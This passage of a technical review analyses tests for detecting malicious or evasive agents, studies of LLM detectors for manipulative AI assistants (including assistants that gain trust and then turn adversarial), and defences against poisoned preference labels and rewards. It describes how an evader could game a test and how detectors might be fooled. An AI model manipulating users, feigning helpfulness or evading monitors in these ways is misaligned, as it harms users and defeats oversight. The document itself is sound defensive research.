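The test by Aguiar and Kashaev has a different weakness: it tolerates large errors only if they average zero, and an adversary has no reason to meet that condition. An adversary who exaggerates every consumer's purchases of one good shifts the average error and could cause a false rejection or a false acceptance. Checking a separate sample against official registers would not reveal this if the adversary altered only the main data. The test also assumes that consumers are independent, and one person editing many records could violate that assumption.

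Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave aside agents that deliberately make poor choices. Such choices are real, so they contain no measurement error, but the detector's allowance for noise still means that a maximiser has to overspend more to pass as a non-maximiser. At these two price lists, if the observer measures exactly but still allows for errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent has to overspend by more than 0.62 on both purchases, or about 10% of its income, before the detector classifies it as a non-maximiser.

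## Deciding whether an agent is malicious

The noise-tolerant detector can at most show whether an agent maximises a utility function. To infer malice from this, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles assume that malicious agents are maximisers. In Krishnamurthy's sensor field, harmless agents are also assumed to choose their positions at random. Under both assumptions, deciding whether an agent is malicious means deciding whether its choices are consistent with utility maximisation.

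### Which error the significance level limits

This test's null hypothesis is that the agent is a utility maximiser, and therefore malicious, so the significance level limits the probability of missing a malicious agent. In security tests, the null hypothesis is usually that nothing is wrong, so the significance level limits the probability of a false accusation.

| | Choices pass | Choices fail |
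|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent | Caught | Missed (Type I error, at most the chosen level) |
| Harmless agent | Accused (Type II error, no set limit) | Cleared |

At a significance level of 5%, the analyst misses at most 5% of malicious agents. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles adapt the probes to reduce the share of harmless agents that the analyst accuses, but that share could still be almost anything. In the two-observation example, the analyst would accuse eight out of nine random agents, because they pass the test. It takes about nine choices at each of the two price lists to bring that share down to 5%.

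### Evaders in a sensor field

Suppose the field has two sensors, 3 apart, and each agent has a budget of 6 for keeping its distance from them. When distance from the second sensor costs twice as much as distance from the first, an evader that maximises √x + √y stays 4 away from the first and 1 away from the second. When the costs are swapped, it stays 1 away from the first and 4 away from the second. These choices are the consistent pair (4,1) and (1,4), so the analyst calls the agent malicious.

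Another agent happens to be at the first sensor when distance from the second is weighted heavily, and at the second sensor when distance from the first is weighted heavily. Its responses, (0,3) and (3,0), are inconsistent, so the analyst judges it not malicious.

An agent can't choose distances independently of one another, though, as it could with ordinary goods. In the middle of a ring of sensors, moving away from one means approaching another. An evader there may have budget left but no better position to move to, whereas Afriat's theorem assumes that a slightly better option is always nearby. The random benchmark is also rough, since an agent that picks a random place in the field doesn't pick uniformly from a budget line.

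### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1% of agents are malicious and always pass the test, while harmless agents pass it 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 agents, 100 malicious and 495 harmless ones pass, so an agent that passes is malicious with probability 17%. If harmless agents instead pass eight times out of nine, the probability is about 1%, almost the same as before the test.

Even the 17% holds only if harmless agents act at random, but a harmless courier's drone that saves fuel may pass the test every time. The table shows the probability that an agent that passes is malicious when some of the harmless agents behave like the courier's drone.

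| Harmless agents with a purpose | If random agents pass 5% of the time | If random agents never pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Better probes and more observations improve the analyst's results from those in the middle column to those in the right-hand column. The improvement is large in the first row and negligible in the others.

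Harmless behaviour, such as choosing what to watch, can satisfy GARP even in a large dataset. Aprem and Krishnamurthy tested the views of 7,605 YouTube videos over 15 months, using the reciprocal of each video's subscriber count as its price. After a random projection to 3,800 dimensions, the data satisfied GARP with probability 0.9. With so many goods and so few observations, random choices would probably have passed too.

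A failed test is reassuring only if malicious agents don't know about the test. An evader that wants to look harmless could choose (1.99, 2.005) at prices (1,2) and (2.005, 1.99) at prices (2,1), which violates GARP. If it maximises √x + √y, each of these choices is as bad for it as losing 11% of its budget on that occasion. One inconsistent pair is enough to fail the exact test, so the evader could do this on two occasions out of 100, choose its best position on the other 98, and lose the equivalent of about 0.2% of its total budget. If the test allows for noise, the evader has to lose more to fail on purpose, but it seems strange to assume that agents are trying to avoid detection and also that they will accept no loss to avoid being detected by this test.

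### Groups that play an equilibrium

In Krishnamurthy's sensor field, each malicious agent's best position depends on where the others are. Testing the agents one at a time could therefore miss some that are acting purposefully.

The natural hypothesis for a group like this is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own response. In general games this may not restrict the data, because for any record of responses, some set of utility functions can explain it. Krishnamurthy therefore considers concave potential games, which have a single concave function of all the agents' responses, called the potential. When one agent changes its own response, the potential rises if and only if that agent benefits. The group then behaves like a single agent maximising the potential under several budgets.

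Write βₖᵖ for the response of agent p in observation k. A theorem that Krishnamurthy takes from Deb states that the record fits equilibrium play in some game of this kind exactly when there are levels φₖ and positive multipliers λₖᵖ such that

φₛ ≤ φₖ + Σₚ λₖᵖ αₖ·(βₛᵖ − βₖᵖ)

for every pair of observations. The level is now the value of the potential, which the whole group shares, while each agent has its own multiplier. This is still a linear program. With five agents and 20 observations, it has 400 inequalities and 120 unknowns.

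Passing the test is not evidence of cooperation, though Krishnamurthy suggests using it to identify malicious cooperation. If each agent satisfies Afriat's inequalities, adding those inequalities gives the group's inequalities. Agents that don't know about each other will therefore pass as long as each is consistent.

Inconsistent agents can also pass in the company of a consistent one. Put the evader that chose (4,1) and (1,4) in a group with the agent that chose (0,3) and (3,0). The evader's cost differences are both 3, and the other agent's are both −3. With multipliers of 2 for the evader and 1 for the other agent, and both levels at 0, each inequality becomes 0 ≤ 6 − 3. More generally, if one agent passes with a positive feasibility margin, the analyst can make everyone else's multipliers so small that their choices don't matter. (The economic reading is that the others' wishes may depend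 on where the first agent is, and it is somewhere different each time.)

Larger groups of random agents therefore pass more easily. If a random agent has a 5% chance of passing alone, a group of five independent random agents passes at least 23% of the time, and a group of ten at least 40%.

Equilibrium play also has many innocent forms. *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) gives agents' power consumption in an energy market as an example of responses an analyst might test for it. *PAC Algorithms for Detecting Nash Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2016) uses a similar test because knowing that a group plays an equilibrium helps predict how information will spread through it. In these applications, passing the test means that the group is predictable.

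### Groups that share a budget

A group might also coordinate by sharing resources. For example, several radars tracking a target might share a limited amount of power. They coordinate in the Pareto-optimal sense if no radar could do better without another doing worse. In Krishnamurthy's version, the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities in each observation, subject to a limit on total cost. The weights represent bargaining power and can change between observations.

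The target can measure the total power, but it may intercept only part of what each radar emits. It therefore knows the group's total response and a minimum for each member. The test looks for a way to divide every total among the members so that each gets at least its known minimum and each member's shares satisfy Afriat's inequalities. This test adds the unknown shares, which the inequalities would multiply by the unknown multipliers, so the analyst can't use an ordinary linear program. Krishnamurthy instead checks GARP with a mixed-integer program, which has a yes-or-no variable for every comparison each member might make.

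Without information about individual members, the test can pass every record. For example, the failing pair from earlier, (1,2.5) at prices (1,2) and (2.5,1) at prices (2,1), passes if these are the totals for two agents. The analyst can assign all of the first good to one agent and all of the second good to the other, and the choices of an agent that only ever gets one good can't contradict each other. Assigning each good to a different agent makes any record pass if there are at least as many agents as goods.

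Now suppose the observer knows that the same agent took all 2.5 units of the second good the first time and all 2.5 units of the first good the second time. That agent's choices violate GARP however the remaining units are divided, so the test fails.

If the observer sees every member's full response, the test amounts to running Afriat's test on each member. It can't distinguish a coordinated group from independent maximisers that face the same prices, because independent maximisers also reach a Pareto-optimal outcome (the first welfare theorem). One radar using less power than its own limit while another exceeds its limit would be better evidence of coordination, since radars that don't coordinate can't transfer power to each other.

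### A change in what the agent wants

An intruder who takes over an agent, or an operator who gives it new orders, may change its utility function partway through the record. Aprem and Krishnamurthy test for one kind of change, in which the agent maximises v(β) before some unknown observation τ and v(β) + c·β from τ onwards. The term c·β adds a fixed amount of utility for every unit of each good.

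After the change, the first-order condition is ∇v(βₖ) + c = λₖαₖ, so the gradient of v is λₖαₖ − c. Afriat's inequalities apply unchanged to observations before τ. From τ onwards, the tangent argument gives

vₛ ≤ vₖ + λₖaₖₛ − c·(βₛ − βₖ),

where vₖ is the value of v at βₖ. No entry of c may exceed the corresponding entry of λₖαₖ, because v never falls as the amounts rise. The effect is as if the favoured goods had become cheaper.

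A bonus like this can explain the failing pair. Suppose that by the second observation the agent had come to like the first good so much that its price was effectively 0.5 instead of 2. Then (1,2.5) would have cost 3 and (2.5,1) only 2.25, so choosing (2.5,1) would not have revealed a preference that contradicts the first choice.

The analyst can solve a linear program for each candidate τ. If the data are noisy, Aprem and Krishnamurthy add the same slack to every inequality and pick the τ that requires the least. The program as printed doesn't fix the scale of the unknowns. Halving the levels, the multipliers, the bonus and the slack together preserves every inequality, so repeatedly halving them brings the slack arbitrarily close to zero for every τ. Requiring each multiplier to be at least 1 would prevent this.

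Their significance test for noisy data is also less well justified than the detector for a fixed utility function. The test's noise term depends on the bonus and the multipliers, which the analyst estimates from the same noisy data. A simulation that holds these estimates fixed may not keep the Type I error rate below the chosen level.

In simulations with a change at observation 26, the method performed about as well as CUSUM, a standard algorithm that adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. This is a good result because CUSUM, unlike the method, was given the utility functions from before and after the change.

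The real data came from a game that Yahoo and O'Reilly Media started in 2005, in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies. Yahoo published a daily "buzz" score measuring how many people were searching for each technology. Aprem and Krishnamurthy used the buzz scores for WiFi and WiMAX, two competing wireless technologies, as the probes and the average share prices as the responses.

The data for 1 to 29 April violated GARP, but those for 1 to 17 April satisfied it. Allowing for a change on 18 April made the whole record consistent, and the smallest bonus that worked was 0 for WiFi and 5.9 for WiMAX. Aprem and Krishnamurthy connect the change to Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip, although they attribute it to a new WiFi product in a figure caption. The match is suggestive, but it is easy to find relevant news for a given date after the event. Treating buzz as a cost is also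 odd, since more searches ought to make the shares more attractive.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy consider changes in utility caused by marketing, advertising and outside events. A takeover could produce the same result, so an analyst who finds a change still has to rule out these ordinary causes. A fixed bonus per unit is also a poor model of a takeover, because an intruder's aims need not resemble the agent's original aims. Splitting the record at the suspected takeover and testing each part separately allows for any change in the utility function. Neither approach will detect an intruder who consistently imitates the agent's old objective.

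### Recognising manipulative AI assistants

Another approach is to have a language model read an AI assistant's behaviour and judge whether the assistant is malicious. This method doesn't depend on whether the assistant maximises anything, so it could in principle tell a harmful purpose from a harmless one.

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to generate conversations between assistants and simulated users. The users faced eight kinds of decision, including financial choices and whether to report unethical behaviour at work. Some assistants had instructions to lead users towards worse decisions. A detector then judged each assistant using Intent-Aware Prompting, which asks a language model to look for manipulation.

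The detector flagged almost no benign assistants, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones on average. Pi and colleagues then had it score manipulation from 0 to 10 and found that a threshold of 2 worked best, which reduced the misses to 20%. This figure may be optimistic if they chose the threshold using the same conversations they tested it on. A lower threshold also tends to flag more benign assistants.

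The yes-or-no detector misses many malicious agents but seldom accuses harmless ones, unlike the test of Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, which, on its own assumptions, seldom misses a malicious agent but may accuse most harmless ones. Even rare false positives matter when few agents are malicious. An analyst who saw no false positives in 300 benign conversations could not rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, if 1% of assistants were malicious and the detector caught 27% of them, only 21% of flagged assistants would be malicious.

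When the malicious assistants planned their strategy beforehand, users complied more often and the manipulation was harder to spot, as shown by lower manipulation scores. With planning and an extra turn of conversation, users accepted the assistant's recommendation in 36% of scenarios, compared with 15% without the extra turn. These users were language models playing a persona, so the percentages may not apply to people.

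Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, worked with records of real people. In each of 25 teams, three people and an AI assistant played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for the first 10 rounds to gain the team's trust, and adversarial for the remaining 15. Language models had to identify the adversarial stretches from the chat, the answers each player selected and how much the players trusted each other, without seeing the questions. (The description of the method is inconsistent about whether they saw the correct answers, which would have made the task much easier.)

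Half of the longer samples were adversarial, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Model | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% (82.6% after fine-tuning) |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | |

The 5-round result for GPT-4.1-mini comes from a version that did not write out its reasoning first. The accuracy for o3 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points because it is based on only 50 samples of 10 rounds. The much narrower intervals that Musaffar and colleagues report presumably come from repeated runs on the same samples.

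Every model without fine-tuning labeled every sample benign when given a single round. After fine-tuning on 50 rounds, GPT-4.1-mini flagged all the adversarial rounds but also about 18% of the benign ones. To deal with these false positives, Musaffar and colleagues classified an assistant as malicious only once the number of flagged rounds exceeded a threshold. A threshold of three gave the best accuracy, about 78%.

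A fixed threshold on the number of flagged rounds becomes less reliable the longer an assistant works, because false alarms accumulate. If each benign round independently has an 18% chance of raising a false alarm, an honest assistant has a 9% chance of exceeding the threshold within 10 rounds and a 67% chance within 25. Judging assistants by the proportion of rounds flagged would avoid this.

A change in an agent's behaviour does not always mean that someone has taken it over. The assistant in these games changed its behaviour after round 10 because being helpful at first was part of its strategy. The results may also be too favourable, since the assistant was not trying to fool this particular detector. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee against an adversary that optimises its behaviour to evade the detector.

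### Evidence of a harmful purpose

In the sensor field, the test assumes that the agent wants to avoid the sensors, because every utility function it considers increases with distance from every sensor. A pass therefore doesn't even show that the agent wants to avoid them. To find out what the agent wants, an analyst needs situations in which harmful and harmless purposes lead to different choices.

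For example, the analyst could put a visible decoy sensor on a courier drone's shortest route. A courier that minimizes fuel use should fly past it, while an evader should go around. Suppose evaders make the detour 90% of the time and couriers 5% of the time, perhaps because of wind or other traffic. A detour is 18 times as likely from an evader as from a courier. If 1% of drones are evaders, one detour raises the probability that a drone is an evader to 15%, and two independent detours raise it to 77%.

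The second detour is this strong as evidence only if it is independent of the first. A courier with a standing reason to avoid the area, such as a rule against flying over a school, would make the same detour every time. Moving the decoy to a different part of the route would help rule out such a reason.

Even a proven wish to avoid sensors isn't necessarily harmful, since someone might avoid them to protect their privacy. The cognitive radars in this literature are adversaries to the drones they track, but they protect whoever is behind them. To call a purpose harmful, the analyst has to say who would be worse off if the agent got what it wanted, and whether the agent had permission to pursue it. An agent's instructions, its messages and the identity of its operator might settle this, but its choices alone can't. In both studies of AI assistants, the researchers could check the detectors'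 results only because they already knew which behaviour was adversarial.

An evader that knows about the decoy can imitate a courier and fly past it. The analyst then learns nothing about the drone's purpose, but if the decoy is a working sensor, it will still have detected the drone.

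## Learning from data that may be corrupted

Decoys work only on an agent that is still making choices. An analyst given a finished dataset has to learn from it even though some records may be false. Several methods limit the resulting errors, but each requires information that can't be learned from the suspect records, such as some labels from a trusted source, the rate at which labels were flipped, or an upper bound on the number of false records.

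### Auditing against trusted labels

An analyst can draw records at random and compare each one with a copy that the adversary could not reach. The share that doesn't match estimates the contamination rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. For an error of at most t with probability at least 1 − δ, it asks for

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

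records. An estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 records, whether the dataset has ten thousand records or ten million.

A smaller sample can show whether any records are false. If 0.5% of the records are false, 598 random records include at least one of them 95% of the time. If all 598 match, the rate is probably below 0.5%, but Shi and colleagues found that even a rate about that low can do serious harm. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% in the same way takes 5,990 records.

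An overall sample is also a poor check on any one topic. If 1% of the data concerns medical advice, a sample of 738 contains about seven medical comparisons. An analyst who cares about medical advice should sample those comparisons separately.

The audit fails if the trusted labels don't show what the annotator originally chose. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and the analyst has a second person label each sampled comparison. Two honest people would disagree 48% of the time. If 10% of the original labels were flipped at random, disagreement would rise only to 48.4%, so the analyst could hardly detect the corruption. Asking the original annotators is not much better, since the people in Wu's experiment seldom noticed that their choices had changed. A sealed copy of the original labels avoids both problems.

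### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose the analyst knows that each label flipped at random with probability ε. If a share q of the recorded votes favours A, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, this turns a recorded share of 0.58 back into 0.60. The votes alone don't determine the flip rate, because a recorded 0.58 could also come from a true share of 0.58 with no flips, or a true share of 0.70 with 30% of the labels flipped. If an audit found that the flip rate was between 5% and 15%, the true share would be between 0.589 and 0.614.

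Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the same correction into the training loss of a language model. If L is the loss on the recorded label and L′ the loss on the opposite label, their method, rDPO, minimises

( (1 − ε)L − εL′ ) / (1 − 2ε).

For example, suppose a model gives the truly preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, so the loss on a correct label is 0.223. With ε = 10%, the corrected loss is 0.050 if the recorded label is correct and 1.783 if it flipped. Weighted by 90% and 10%, these average 0.223, the same as the loss without flipped labels.

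For log-linear policies and data that cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The error therefore vanishes as the data grow. Keeping the bound at the same level takes about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as much at 40%.

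Conservative DPO, an older method based on label smoothing, adds the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but moves the estimate further from the truth. The table shows the results of both methods when ε is 10% and the true share for A is 0.60.

| What happened to the votes | Recorded share | rDPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped at random | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.564 |
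| 10% replaced by votes for B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.532 |
| 10% flipped, all of them votes for A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction fails in the last two rows because the errors all favour B, so knowing their rate is not enough. An analyst who also knew that the false votes all went to B could divide 0.54 by 0.9 and recover 0.60.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability that a preference label is flipped vary between comparisons, which suits annotators who make more mistakes on some kinds of questions. The method helps only if its model of the flips is right, and an adversary has no reason to follow that model.

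Even random flips at a known rate cause problems when data are limited. With only one label per pair, a flexible network can lower the rDPO loss without limit by growing more confident in all the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues assume the rate is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, which could give the wrong rate if the validation labels are also corrupt. In an experiment with up to 30% random flips, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that rDPO and conservative DPO both slowed the decline in performance but still did noticeably worse at the higher rates.

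### Deleting or down-weighting suspect records

Without a flip rate, an analyst might look for the false records themselves. One approach is to keep the largest subset of choices that satisfies GARP, as the Houtman-Maks index does, and delete the rest. The deleted records are exactly the false ones if keeping any group of false records would require deleting a larger number of honest ones. Otherwise, the subset may include false records.

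Suppose an agent that maximises √x + √y has an income of 6 and buys (4,1) at prices (1,2). It shops twice more at prices (1.2,1), and an intruder replaces both of those purchases with (5,0).

| | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (5,0) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1,2) | 6 (chosen) | 5 |
| At prices (1.2,1), twice | 5.8 | 6 (false records) |

Each of the two false records contradicts the honest one, so restoring consistency requires deleting either the honest record or both false ones. Deleting the honest record removes less data, but the remaining records then imply that the agent prefers (5,0) to (4,1), although its utility is 2.24 for (5,0) and 3 for (4,1).

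Adding more honest records does not necessarily help. If we add 97 honest purchases at prices (r,1), with the same income and r at least 2, the agent can't afford (4,1) or (5,0) at any of these prices, so the new purchases never contradict the false ones. Only 2% of the records are then false, but the largest consistent subset still includes both false records and excludes the honest purchase of (4,1).

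Luo and colleagues lower the weight of suspect comparisons instead of deleting them. Each comparison has a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that its label reports the true preference and not the opposite. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, a label with a weight of 1/2 has no effect, and a label with a weight of 0 counts as a vote for the other answer. The method works as follows:

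1. Train the model with ordinary DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. Measure how strongly the model contradicts each label, relative to the typical spread of its margins.
3. Lower the weight of each label that it contradicts by more than a set amount. A penalty keeps all the other weights at exactly 1. The penalty levels off for low weights, so a label that the model contradicts strongly enough can drop to 0.
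4. Train the model again with the new weights, and repeat.

When Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random, ordinary DPO's win rate fell as the flip rate rose, but this method's did not. The method even did better than ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, perhaps because those labels contain mistakes too.

No method can identify every flipped label from one vote per comparison. Suppose the analyst knows the true preference rates and thinks each label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. If 60% of people prefer A and the label says B, the best guess is that the label was flipped, but that guess is wrong 40% of the time. If 90% prefer A, it is wrong 10% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n. For 20,000 comparisons, this means honest annotators could vote against the true preference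 only about once in 20,000 votes.

They also prove that their method recovers the direction of the preferences in a linear model, even if a fixed share of the labels is flipped. The proof requires preferences to become clearer as the dataset grows, with the gaps growing faster than log n. Which labels are flipped may depend on the content of the answers but not on the annotators' votes, so the theorem does not cover an adversary who sees the votes before choosing which labels to flip.

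The first fit must also be closer to the true preferences than to their reverse. The objective has the same value if the analyst reverses every label and replaces every w with 1 − w, so it can't be used to determine which version is true. An analyst who starts from ordinary DPO is assuming that most of the labels are right. If an adversary controls most of the labels on some topic, the method may reverse the honest ones.

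### Why more data does not remove the bias

Suppose A receives 54% of the votes against B, and the analyst knows only that an adversary may have replaced up to 10% of them. If the adversary replaced the full 10% with votes for B, A's true share is 60%. If the replacements were all votes for A, its true share is 48.9%, and people prefer B. Collecting more votes reduces the standard error, from about 1.6 percentage points with a thousand votes to 0.05 with a million, but it doesn't narrow the range from 48.9% to 60%, because either true share would produce the same 54%.

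This problem doesn't arise when flips are random and occur at a known rate, because the analyst can correct for them. It also doesn't arise in the theorem of Luo and colleagues, where preferences become so clear that an honest label almost never contradicts them.

Robust estimators keep the bias from corrupted data small but do not remove it. Suppose a learner wants the typical speed in a set of recorded journeys, and an adversary can alter 5% of them. The adversary can move the mean arbitrarily far by entering extreme speeds, but it can move the median only to about the 55th percentile of the original speeds. If those speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the median shifts by at most about 1.3 km/h. Collecting more journeys does not reduce this maximum shift if the adversary can still alter 5% of them.

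*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a comparable limit for learning a policy from stored data. When decisions span H steps, and rewards and transitions are linear in d features, every method can fall short of the best policy by an amount proportional to Hdε, where ε is the share of corrupted data. It also shows that learning without knowing ε is generally impossible in this setting, so the analyst would need an audit or another outside limit on ε.

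*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) gives methods for learning from human comparisons when an adversary corrupts a share ε of them, either by flipping the labels or by altering the recorded behaviour. The methods have provable guarantees, which depend on how well the data cover the possible behaviour, since an adversary can concentrate on options with few records.

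### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training assumes that the true distribution lies within a set distance of the recorded one and minimises the loss under the worst distribution in that range. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this to language models. Part of the method allows up to a share ρ of each recorded label's probability to belong to the opposite label. In the worst case, this adds ρ times the model's margin to the loss whenever the model agrees with the recorded label.

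Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding larger margins, but this loss is lowest when the margin is

ln( (1 − ρ) / ρ ).

With ρ at 10%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the recorded label. The loss does not reverse any individual label, so a false label still pulls the estimate in the wrong direction.

If many votes concern the same pair, the loss shrinks the leader's share from q to q(1 − ρ), or treats the pair as tied if q(1 − ρ) is below one half. In the example where the adversary replaced 10% of the votes with votes for B, the recorded 54% becomes a tie. A tie is reasonable when we don't know which answer people prefer, but it doesn't recover the true 60%.

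Jian and Yang tested this part of TPO on a language model with about 1 billion parameters, flipping between 10% and 40% of the training labels. Every method became less accurate as the share of flipped labels rose. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, as its design would suggest. In another test, an attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest differences in reward. Dr. DPO, another method that hedges against worst-case noise, did well when the share of flipped labels was low, and TPO did best when it was higher.

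These results may be too favourable to the defences, because Jian and Yang chose the settings for each method using clean validation data. A developer who has such data already has trusted labels. The largest flip rate they tried as a setting for rDPO was 20%, so when 30% or 40% of the preferences were flipped, rDPO corrected for too few flips. The preferences came from a program that scored texts for fear and anger, so the methods might rank differently with human annotators.

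*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) uses distributionally robust optimisation to reconstruct the utilities of a coordinated group from revealed preferences. Like TPO, it protects against distributions within the chosen distance, but the guarantee does not cover an adversary who can move the data further.

### Keeping every objective that fits

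Most IRL methods choose one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set and choose the action whose worst loss over the set is smallest. If the true reward is in the set, the actual loss can't exceed this worst-case loss. They call this worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. A large value means that every action has a large loss under at least one reward that fits the data.

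*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* builds a set of possible rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst declares how far, at most, each demonstrator could fall short of optimal behaviour, and keeps the rewards consistent with all these limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the declared limits are correct, and some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has a small declared shortfall, the set comes close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal. A second guarantee doesn't need near-optimal behaviour, but it requires demonstrators varied enough to rule out each wrong reward.

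For example, suppose the rewards for two routes, A and B, add up to 1, and the true values are 0.6 and 0.4. An honest driver takes A on 80% of days and falls short of the optimum by 0.04. The analyst sets a limit of 0.05 on this shortfall. If A were better by g, the driver would lose 0.2g, and if B were better by g, the driver would lose 0.8g. A's lead must therefore be between −0.0625 and 0.25, a range that includes the true lead of 0.2. The safest policy takes A on 80% of days and loses at most 0.05.

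Now an adversary adds a driver who always takes B and persuades the analyst to declare the same limit of 0.05. A's lead seems to be at most 0.05, which excludes the true value. The safest policy takes A on only 44% of days and appears to lose at most 0.028, but it actually loses 0.111. The false driver has shrunk the set of possible rewards and made the guarantee look stronger. Some rewards still fit both drivers, so the analyst sees no sign of the corruption.

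An analyst who knows that at most k demonstrators are false can leave out each possible group of k in turn, find the rewards that fit the remaining demonstrators, and combine all these rewards into one set. That set must contain the true reward if the limits for the honest demonstrators are correct. In the example with k = 1, A's lead could be anywhere from −1 to 0.25. The safest policy takes A on 20% of days, with a guaranteed loss of at most 0.2 and an actual loss of 0.16. The guarantee is now true, but it isn't useful with only two demonstrators when either might be lying.

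### Poisoned rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner receives rewards directly, so an adversary can falsify the rewards instead of the choices. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an adversary who makes the smallest change to the rewards that leaves a target policy better than every other by a fixed margin.

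Such an adversary has no reason to lower a rival policy's score further than the gap requires. A rival that trails by exactly the gap may have scored higher under the true rewards, so the learner can work out which true rewards would have led to the poisoned ones. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across those possible rewards. That policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards.

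In an example with four states, the attacker's target policy has a true score of −0.42, the defence scores 0.03, and the best possible score is 0.34. (The text beside the example swaps the target policy's true and poisoned scores.) The guarantee depends on the attacker making no larger change than necessary. If the attacker lowers every rival policy's score slightly more than that, a learner that looks for rivals whose scores trail the target's by exactly the gap finds none and adopts the target policy.

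*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when a reward-poisoning attack can succeed in a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. The adversary sees everything and can change each reward before the learner receives it. An attack counts as successful if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes and the average change to the rewards per episode shrinks towards zero.

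The test solves a convex optimisation problem to find the false rewards that give the target action the largest lead over its alternatives in every state the target policy visits. These rewards must be linear in the features, stay within a size limit and leave the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged. The attack can succeed exactly when the largest lead is positive. The adversary then has to alter rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a no-regret learner does less and less often.

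If the largest lead is zero or negative, a small attack fails even against a standard learner with no defence. Suppose there is one state and three actions, and the target action's features are the average of the other two actions' features. Any linear reward then gives the target the average of the other two rewards, so the target's reward can't be higher than both. If each action had a separate feature instead, the adversary could lower the rewards of the other two.

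Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested this result on environments that are not exactly linear, using learned linear approximations. The predictions matched how hard the attacks were in practice, but the proof does not extend to the original environments. The result also doesn't show which records of choices an adversary could usefully falsify in IRL, where the learner infers the rewards.

### When most records may be false

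Suppose half the records show A chosen over B by 70 to 30, and the other half show B chosen over A by the same margin. An adversary may have written either half. Both possibilities produce the same dataset, so any method gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong about the preference in at least one of them. If more than half the records may be false, an adversary can imitate several different honest populations at once. More computing power or a better algorithm can't help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the real population from the invented ones.

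*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two approaches. The learner can return a short list of answers, one of which should be close to the truth. If only 20% of the records are honest, the adversary can use the rest to invent four populations the same size as the honest one, so the list needs at least five answers. The learner can also use a few verified records to choose from the list. In the example above, 15 verified votes on A and B would identify the right half about 95% of the time.

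*A Data Prism* (2017) studies workers who each judge whether the items in a random selection are true or false. Only a small share of the workers need to be reliable, and the others can coordinate their lies. The number of items that must be verified to get most of the answers right depends on that share and the desired accuracy, but not on the total number of items.

We can only use the verified records to choose an answer from the list, so the result is no more accurate than the best answer on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists, which also limited the accuracy of the final choice. It describes the best way to combine a few trusted records with many untrusted ones as still an open question.
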